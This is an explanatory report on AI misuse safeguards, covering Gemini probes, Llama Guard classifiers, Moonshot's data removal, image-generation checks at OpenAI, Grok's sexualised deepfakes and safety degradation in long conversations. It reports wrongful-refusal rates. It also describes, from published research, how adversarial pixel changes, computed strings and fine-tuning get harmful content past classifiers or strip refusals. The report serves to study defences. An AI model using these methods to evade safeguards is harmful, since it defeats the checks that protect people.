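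To fix this, Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines its scores rather than training it on long prompts, which they found made training more than ten times as expensive. One new design takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt. Another averages the scores within each run of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, harmless text elsewhere in the prompt would no longer hide the 10 suspicious tokens, provided they were consecutive.

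The best probes checked prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In a combined system, the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the rest, about 8% of the total. This system made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Kramár and colleagues trained the new probes only on shorter prompts, so their success on long ones is good evidence that the design works on long prompts. That evidence covers only one kind of harm, and the new designs did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers. The probes are a strong response to dilution but not a general defence against jailbreaks. Google has since used what it learned to deploy probes in Gemini against cyberattacks.

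### Reading the Gemini 3 model cards

A model card is a short document that describes a model's main features, limits and test results. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish the results of adversarial tests. Google has published cards for its later models, but a card can omit the most useful numbers.

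Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* give only changes from the previous generation:

| Automated test | 3 Pro compared with 2.5 Pro | 3 Flash compared with 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −10.4% | −3.1% |
| Safety in several languages | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| Image safety | +3.1% | −2.3% |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% | −10.4% |

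A minus sign in the safety rows almost certainly means fewer violations, because Google says Gemini 3 Pro is safer overall and labels the increase for images "non-egregious", a word it uses for failures. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have violated policy less often with text and more often with images, while Gemini 3 Flash improved on both.

The size of the image problem is much less clear. Google describes the changes as absolute, which presumably means percentage points. An increase of 3.1 points would roughly quadruple the rate if Gemini 2.5 Pro broke policy on 1% of the image prompts, but would be fairly small if it broke policy on 30%.

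Readers can still work out some minimum violation rates, because a rate cannot be negative. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the image test must have been at least 3.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the text test must have been at least 10.4%, or it could not have fallen that far. Both rates come from an automated grader, and Google found that many of the answers it flagged were harmless.

Adding up the changes from one card to the next would not give a reliable long-term trend, because Google revises its tests and warns that results in different cards are not directly comparable. The changes also can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is safer with text or with images, since neither row gives a starting score. An outside test with absolute scores is more useful here, such as Ma and colleagues' test of image jailbreaks, on which Gemini 3 Pro did badly.

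Gemini 3 Pro accepts up to a million tokens, but its model card reports no safety results for long prompts. The card lists jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks, and Google DeepMind calls them "still an open research problem" despite an improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human red-teamers found that the model followed the content policies at least as well as its predecessor, but the card gives no success rate for their attacks.

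### Restricted access to Gemini 4

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, at first only to trusted cybersecurity defenders. It planned a general release after improving the safeguards, according to Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026). Restricting access works against every kind of jailbreak, including undiscovered ones, because most attackers cannot reach the model. After general release, protection depends on the new safeguards.

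Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, dates Argon's card to 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the severity of jailbreaks as well as the model's robustness to them, with separate assessments for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. Severity matters because a jailbreak that obtains one vague answer is much less dangerous than one that works on most requests in a field. But strong safeguards in these two fields would not show that Google had fixed earlier models' weakness with images, because the confirmed failures in those models mostly involved sexual and hateful content.

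## Open-weight models: Meta's image classifier and Moonshot's data removal

Google could reserve Gemini 4 Argon for trusted users because the model ran on computers that Google controlled. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. This helps researchers and lets organisations keep their data on their own machines, but it leaves the developer with fewer ways to stop a jailbreak. Meta responded by publishing classifiers that others could run alongside its models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit the harmful knowledge that a jailbreak could extract.

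### What a developer gives up

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to filter its inputs and outputs, and the developer has no user accounts to review. The only safeguards that come with the download are those trained into the model, and further training can undo some of them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently defeat existing methods of making safeguards hard to remove. In the paper's experiments, attacks of up to 10,000 steps on a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, a pace at which 300 steps would take about half an hour.

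Refusals are easy to remove because safety training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place. Earlier research quoted in the paper describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and a little more training can remove it.

Open-weight models are also difficult to repair. When testers broke through GPT-5's safeguards, OpenAI could patch the system for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

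Some attackers use a service that somebody else has built on an open-weight model, so they can only type messages or upload files. Others run the model themselves and may not need a jailbreak at all. Meta's classifiers can stop only the first group, while Moonshot's data removal might hinder both.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision in November 2024. Earlier versions of Llama Guard accepted only text, but this one also accepts an image. It can classify either the user's prompt or the model's written answer. It classifies the answer together with the prompt, which makes it an exchange classifier. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any hazards it found.

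*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, sexual content and indiscriminate weapons. The privacy category covers identifying a real person from a picture, whether or not the name is correct. Without retraining the main model, an operator can use the classifier to enforce a rule like the one OpenAI trained into GPT-4V.

Meta built the classifier by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images. People wrote prompts to go with images, and Meta used its own models to generate safe answers and jailbroke them to get harmful ones. People or a larger Llama model then labelled the examples. The final set had 22,500 examples for judging prompts and 40,034 for judging answers. In some examples, Meta left out hazard categories that did not apply and reordered the rest, so that the classifier would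 learn to use the list it was given instead of memorising it.

Chi and colleagues compared the result with GPT-4o, which received the same list of hazards:

| Classifier and task | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompts | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, answers | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, answers | 78.8% | 24.3% |

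GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify the material, and the researchers counted each refusal as "unsafe". This overstated how often GPT-4o judged harmless material to be unsafe. Llama Guard also had an advantage because the test came from Meta and used the categories on which Meta had trained the classifier.

A prompt can be harder to classify than the answer to it. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who uploads a picture of several objects and asks, "how do I buy this". The request may be harmless or harmful depending on which object the user means, which is usually clear from the answer.

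The classifier's performance also varied by hazard. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both catching harmful answers and avoiding false alarms, was 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons but 0.698 for child exploitation.

Chi and colleagues recommend checking both prompts and answers. If an operator's traffic resembled the test set, the two checks together would flag between 5.2% and 6.8% of harmless conversations, depending on how often both wrongly flagged the same conversation. At 10,000 harmless conversations a day, that means 520 to 680 false positives. Many operators would consider that too high, and any operator can switch off the check on prompts.

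### How altered images affected the classifier

Because Meta published the classifier's weights, attackers can use their own copy to work out how to fool it. Chi and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful conversations that included an image. A program repeatedly adjusted the pixels in whichever direction made a verdict of "safe" more likely. The table shows how often the classifier then passed harmful material as safe:

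| Largest change to each pixel value, on a scale of 255 | Harmful prompts passed | Harmful answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 21% | 6% |
| 8 | 70% | 22% |
| 128 | 82% | 27% |
| 255 (no limit) | 82% | 27% |

Changing pixel values by 8 out of 255 left the picture recognisable but got most harmful prompts past the classifier. The attack was much less effective against the classifier's judgments of answers, even when the attacking program could replace the image entirely.

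Altering the image misleads Meta's classifier less when it checks answers than when it checks prompts. The image is much of the evidence about the prompt, but altering it doesn't change the answer, and the classifier relies mainly on the harmful instructions the answer contains. A similar experiment with text supports this explanation. Adding a computed string of characters to the user's prompt raised the share of harmful prompts passed as safe from 4% to 72%, but the share of harmful answers passed as safe rose only from 16% to 30%. When the researchers put the string in the answer itself, the classifier passed 75% of harmful answers.

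The check on answers is therefore not hard to fool in itself, but it is safer because attackers have less control over what it reads. An attacker would first have to jailbreak the main model and then make it write the misleading string in its answer. The experiment also favoured the attacker because the program knew the harmful answer in advance, which a real attacker usually would not.

However, a classifier that relies on the answer and makes little use of the picture could easily miss cases like the rooftop photograph in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*. Chi and colleagues did not test such cases.

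### Llama Guard 4

Meta's next version, Llama Guard 4 (2025), has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. It replaces the previous generation's main text classifier and vision classifier. It processes text and images together and can classify images in conversations with several turns. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to use it with Llama 4 and Llama 3 models and shows a message with two images, whereas Llama Guard 3 Vision supported only one.

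The new version has a fourteenth hazard category for abuse of code interpreters, the tools in which a model runs programs. Operators can also rewrite the categories for their own products, so when a new kind of misuse appears, they can describe it to the classifier without retraining it. The documentation gives no error rates or other evidence of how well the classifier follows a rewritten list, and refers readers to a separate model card for technical details.

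Meta optimised Llama Guard 3 Vision for English, did not design it to judge images without text, and does not support using it on AI-generated images. The last limit matters because attackers can easily generate images. Meta's classifiers also do not accept speech, so an operator would have to transcribe it first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Long prompts may also be a problem, because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on sequences of 8,192 tokens, while Anthropic's longest many-shot attacks ran to nearly 70,000.

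### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Removing training data suits an open-weight model because no jailbreak can draw out knowledge that the model never learned, so the developer does not have to anticipate the attack. Whoever runs the model also cannot switch this protection off, whereas they can switch off a classifier.

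Moonshot had reason to want protections beyond refusals. UK and US government testers had examined its previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), even though nobody had retrained it first.

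Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro's hacking ability rose steadily as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the rise to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect of the data removal with its own test, in which a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. A version trained with the data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

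Without the data removal, the new model would have improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that succeeds on about four out of five tasks is still very useful to an attacker.

Moonshot's aim was also modest. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By that standard the removal made a difference, because K3.1 Pro went from scoring above DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash (85.7% on the same test) to scoring below it.

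The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested K3.1 Pro on three cyber ranges (simulated networks for long attacks). K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The result fits Moonshot's promise to stay behind the best closed models. It also means that anyone can now download an ability that only closed models had a few months earlier.

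### Why the effect was small

Moonshot probably started removing data too late. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and removing material from later stages of training would not erase what the model had already learned.

Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Someone looking for a security flaw has to read code closely, work out how it behaves and test a guess, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. Moonshot deliberately kept the training that teaches those skills. A model can hardly program well without being able to find mistakes in code, so that ability is harder to remove than a plum cake recipe, which a model doesn't need to be a good cook.

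The test gave the model the source code and a hint, so the model needed to remember less. The drop might have been larger if the model had been required to find the flaw without a hint.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tried data removal under much more favourable conditions. They trained language models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. That subject also depends more on specific facts.

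The filter first searched each document for words from a list of suspicious terms and kept every document with fewer than two matches, which was more than 90% of them. In the full version, a small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to discard. This used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more matches.

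The researchers tested the filtered models with biology questions that experts consider related to threats but harmless in themselves. Many of the original questions were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

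The researchers then tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. They also kept their protection after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text, which matters because many organisations adapt open models to their own work without meaning to weaken them.

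The study's main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful material but not on other material. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid it. But circuit breaking helped more than filtering when the prompt began with 16 example questions and answers, much like a short many-shot attack. Combining the two methods made the models robust to these prompts.

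### When the prompt supplies the missing material

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the information it lacked, because a model can explain material in its prompt even if it never saw that material in training. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models had to rely on memory when they weren't given the summaries, but they did well when the prompt included the relevant one.

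Models with circuit breaking resisted these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the summaries, all the defences failed. Circuit breaking can therefore help against a customer who can only send prompts, but not against someone who has the weights and the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness may add little danger, because a person who can find the right document could read it without the model. Their test questions were also designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary at hand, so a good score shows that the model can understand the summary, not that it can turn technical papers into a workable plan.

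Long context windows weaken the objection. K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, enough for 100 documents of 10,000 tokens each. Few people could read that much technical material quickly and connect the useful parts, but a capable model might. A long prompt can also contain hundreds of worked examples, and Anthropic found that models learn more from examples as their number grows. The prompt could then replace some of the training that the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues tested only single summaries, so their results don't show how much of the missing ability a long prompt would restore.

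For hacking, the missing material is especially hard to keep out of the prompt because it is often a program's source code, which programmers paste into models every day for good reasons. A photograph of a page could supply the same information to a model that reads images. Data removal therefore protects against any form of request, but only if the request doesn't contain the missing information.

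A developer that runs its own model can use this weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the sensitive material, then giving trusted users access to a database that contains it. The developer can also check what other users put in their prompts, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. Once the weights are public, anyone running their own copy of the model can decide what material to give it.

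## Restrictions on generated images at OpenAI and xAI

When a model can edit photographs, the harmful result may be the picture itself, such as a fake nude of a real person. OpenAI launched image editing in ChatGPT in March 2025 with checks before and after generation, and strengthened those checks in 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was much more permissive with its chatbot, Grok. The company did not restrict edits of real people until January 2026, after users had made large numbers of sexualised images of women and children.

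### The checks on a ChatGPT image

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the first version of the image generator, which OpenAI built into GPT-4o itself. It could alter uploaded photos and make pictures that passed for photographs. Without safeguards, people could use it to alter photos in ways that harmed the people in them, or to draw instructions for making weapons.

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a change. In the 2025 version, the request went through these stages:

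1. The chat model read the request and could refuse to start the image generator.
2. If it went ahead, classifiers checked the text and the uploaded photo and could block the request before the generator drew anything.
3. Once the picture existed, more classifiers looked for sexual images of children, and a monitor judged the picture against OpenAI's policies. The monitor is a reasoning model that can read images. The user saw the picture only if it passed.

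By April 2026, OpenAI was running dedicated text classifiers before the image generator, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The monitor now checked input text and images as well as the generated image. OpenAI's main concern was that the new model's greater realism would make deepfakes more convincing.

The new model could also draw dense, accurate diagrams. OpenAI asked it for pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert reviewed them. In a few cases, the expert judged them accurate enough to help. OpenAI therefore wrote an image version of its biological safety policy, which the monitor applies to all inputs and outputs.

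OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a new check that analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together and is meant to catch malicious edits. A request to take off the cover is harmless with a photo of a sofa but not with a photo of someone in bed. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* describes the same problem, and the check resembles an exchange classifier for text.

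### What the first version blocked

In 2025 OpenAI measured both unsafe results and wrongful refusals. It replayed thousands of conversations from outside red-teamers, who had been free to use jailbreaks, and added synthetic conversations and text prompts based on realistic use. It ran each set with the blocking in stages 2 and 3 alone, and again with the chat model's refusals as well:

| Test | Unsafe, blocking only | Unsafe, with refusals too | Wrongly refused, blocking only | Wrongly refused, with refusals too |
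|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers' conversations | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The chat model's refusals stopped some unsafe images that the filters missed, but also blocked many acceptable requests. On the red-teamers' conversations, adding these refusals to the filters cut unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. The effect was largest for violent, abusive or hateful images, where unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%.

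On realistic prompts, the system almost never wrongly refused, but about 7% of results were unsafe, a higher rate than on the deliberate attacks. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but ordinary-looking requests may contain fewer signs of harm for the filters to detect. The prompts came from OpenAI's risk categories, so the rate across all images people make with ChatGPT is probably much lower.

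### Children, public figures and private people

The strictest rule in 2025 barred users from editing realistic photos of children, though ChatGPT could draw a realistic child from a text description, within its other policies. To enforce the rule, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads into realistic children, realistic adults and everything else. It recognised 97% of 1,113 realistic pictures of children, but about a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat unclear cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit photos of themselves.

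OpenAI also used a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn to compare uploads with known child abuse images. The company rejected confirmed matches, reported them to the US clearing house for such material and banned the accounts that uploaded them.

OpenAI became more permissive about images of adult public figures. It had tried to prevent DALL·E from depicting any public figure, but its 2025 image generator could depict adult public figures, which OpenAI hoped would help with education, satire and political speech. The bans on erotic, violent and hateful content still applied, and public figures could opt out of being depicted.

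The same content rules covered uploaded photos of private adults, and OpenAI said it had heightened safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Refusing to name the person in a photo, as GPT-4V did, would not protect private adults, because an edit can humiliate someone the model has not identified. OpenAI does not mention an opt-out for private people or a check that the person in a photo has agreed to the edit. Victims who learn of the abuse can report it afterwards.

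### Results for the 2026 versions

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI then worked out which checks would have caught the ones that broke its policy. It tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the model can reason and use tools before it draws:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
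| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| All pictures that were either safe or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Using two checks helped a great deal because they often failed on different pictures. In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 (69%) of the 87 forbidden pictures that the image check missed, not far below the 77.2% it caught overall.

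Thinking mode was just as safe, even though a smaller share of its forbidden pictures was caught. OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so it produced far fewer forbidden ones. Those that remained were probably harder to recognise.

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, on a new set of prompts. An unsafe picture would have reached the user 1.64% of the time with Images 2.0, 1.41% with Flare and 1.09% with Sunburst. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test does not show whether the joint analysis of photo and prompt made the system safer.

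The unsafe rate for sexual prompts fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the drop may reflect only a few pictures. The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which case Images 2.0 would have produced four unsafe pictures and Sunburst one.

The same results suggest that the model itself does little to prevent sexual images. When the prompt was sexual, Sunburst produced a harmless picture only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1% of attempts. With hateful prompts, 87.7% of attempts ended in a harmless picture. A failure of the filters would therefore matter most for sexual prompts.

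OpenAI did not publish false-positive rates for the two 2026 versions, so it is unclear whether they refuse more harmless requests than the 2025 version did.

### What a check on the finished picture can see

A filter that checks the finished picture can stop jailbreaks that nobody at the company has thought of, provided they end in a recognisable forbidden picture. Suppose an image generator must not draw plum cakes. A user might ask for one in Welsh, describe it without naming it, or arrive at it through a series of small edits. A filter on the prompt has to recognise each of these methods, but the finished picture looks like a plum cake whichever one the user chose.

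According to OpenAI's figures, the image check caught more forbidden pictures than the prompt check in both modes, and the gap was wider in thinking mode. The image check also covers many kinds of harm, since its monitor applies all of OpenAI's image policies. But it missed 13% of forbidden pictures in instant mode and 23% in thinking mode.

Some harms are not visible in the picture itself. A picture of a woman in swimwear could look the same whether she took it on holiday or a colleague made it from a photo of her at work. Comparing it with the uploaded photo would show that her clothes had changed, but not whether she had agreed to the change. A realistic picture of two politicians shaking hands is misleading only if they never met. OpenAI acknowledges that people may also bully someone with images whose meaning only the victim would understand.

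Neither 2026 test measured how well the checks work against attackers who study them and adapt. OpenAI describes the later test as a "fixed adversarial test set". Meta's image classifier was harder to fool when it checked written answers, because attackers had little control over them. Image editing may weaken that advantage, since the attacker supplies much of an edited photo.

### How people used Grok

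xAI built Grok into X, the social network that Musk also owns. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask for a sexualised version in plain words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that people undressed children this way and put them in sexual poses. She puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

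Internal documents suggest that Grok's team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

xAI's first restriction came around 9 January 2026, when it limited image generation on X to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but not what they could make. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days.

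On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to all users on X, including those who paid. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok would also refuse to generate new images of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing, but only where such images were illegal. X enforced this second restriction by geoblocking, which restricts a feature according to the user's location, the German broadcaster DW reported.

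On the evening of the announcement, reporters could still use the separate Grok app to make revealing images of a person from a free account, according to techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026). TechSpot also mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass, and The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that it was not yet working. The wording of the announcement may explain part of this, since it described restrictions on the Grok account on X and reporters were using the app. A check on every finished image, regardless of the product used, would have covered the app too.

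### A jailbreak or a permissive rule

Musk blamed "user requests" and occasional "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts". Such hacking would be a jailbreak, but before January Grok often complied when people simply asked. X's announcement of a new restriction on swimwear edits implies that it had previously allowed at least some of them. Some of the pictures may have been illegal even if X's rules allowed them.

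After 14 January, a user who disguised a request to get it past the new block was using a jailbreak. If a plain request to the Grok account still worked, the block had failed without any attack. The app may not have been covered by the new rule at all. These cases need different remedies, because training a model to resist disguised requests does not stop it from fulfilling requests that the rules allow.

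Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users stated that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This result is particularly poor because the users had disclosed the lack of consent, which a filter usually cannot detect. The News International repeated the finding in October without dating the tests, so it is weak evidence of how Grok behaves now.

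### The investigations of X

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued its inquiry.

Ofcom could not extend the inquiry to the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act covers what people share on X, but not a chatbot that creates an illegal image for one user in private, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X's January restriction had a similar gap.

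Ofcom planned to test X, and Grok on X, in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Its latest update, dated 14 October, does not include results from these tests (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In that update, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to Grok.

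By early December, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block X in Britain.

The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had also not reached a decision. The act requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

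### The EU ban on nudification apps

After the outrage over Grok, EU lawmakers also agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports. The law adding the ban to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

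*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the legal text of the ban, which covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, with a narrow exception under national law.

A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

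- It intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

The second condition applies to general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Grok, whether or not the company's own rules allowed the picture. Safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, so a provider could not easily excuse itself by calling a simple, well-known trick a jailbreak. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report, which makes fixing known attacks a legal duty. A safeguard that lets through about 1% of deliberate attacks might still count as adequate, but authorities have not yet settled what "reliably" means.

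The ban is narrower than X's own January rule in one respect. It may not cover some of the edits that caused the outcry, because putting someone in a bikini is offensive but doesn't necessarily expose their intimate parts. Draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though Jarovsky notes that for small companies the limit is the lower figure. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

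The European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. App stores are often the main route to these apps, so removing the apps from stores could reduce their use even if the developers ignore the law. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December.

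## Long conversations: safeguards that weaken over many turns

A chatbot's safeguards can also fail when nobody is trying to break them. Many-shot jailbreaking requires an attacker to write a long prompt, but an ordinary conversation can grow just as long over days or weeks, and the user may be in distress. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic now test their models on conversations with many turns, but they have published very little about how long those conversations are.

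### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT extensively. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, filed a lawsuit (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, Ars Technica). Their claims are allegations until a court rules on them.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, shortly after The New York Times reported on the case. OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who used ChatGPT during acute crises. It did not name the Raines or say whether its safeguards had failed their son.

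OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grew, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned their intent, but give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules many messages later. OpenAI did not say how often its safeguards failed or after how many messages the problem starts.

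OpenAI also said the classifiers meant to block harmful answers sometimes let material through because they underestimated how serious it was. This made the first problem worse, since the classifiers are there to catch the model's mistakes.

OpenAI did not explain why long conversations weaken safety training. One likely reason is that most safety training examples are short. Another is that a model's earlier replies become part of its input, so a slightly too permissive reply can make another more likely. Even without any weakening, the danger may be hard to spot because it is spread over several messages, none of which is alarming alone, much as the rooftop photograph in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* changes the meaning of a harmless text.

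### Switching to a reasoning model

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the conversation. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, which it trains with deliberative alignment, apply safety guidelines more consistently.

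By late September OpenAI was testing the routing system. In response to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post that the router chooses a model for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will identify the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Because the router chooses a model for each message, a conversation that turns serious late can still get the more careful reasoning model. But the router must first detect the distress, which is hardest when the signs appear gradually. The reasoning model also receives the same long history, so switching helps only if that model handles long conversations better.

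### Retraining in October 2025

On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. It had written detailed guides to good and bad responses, and more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or giving advice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August. The scores are the share of answers that did not break policy:

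| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, statements of intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

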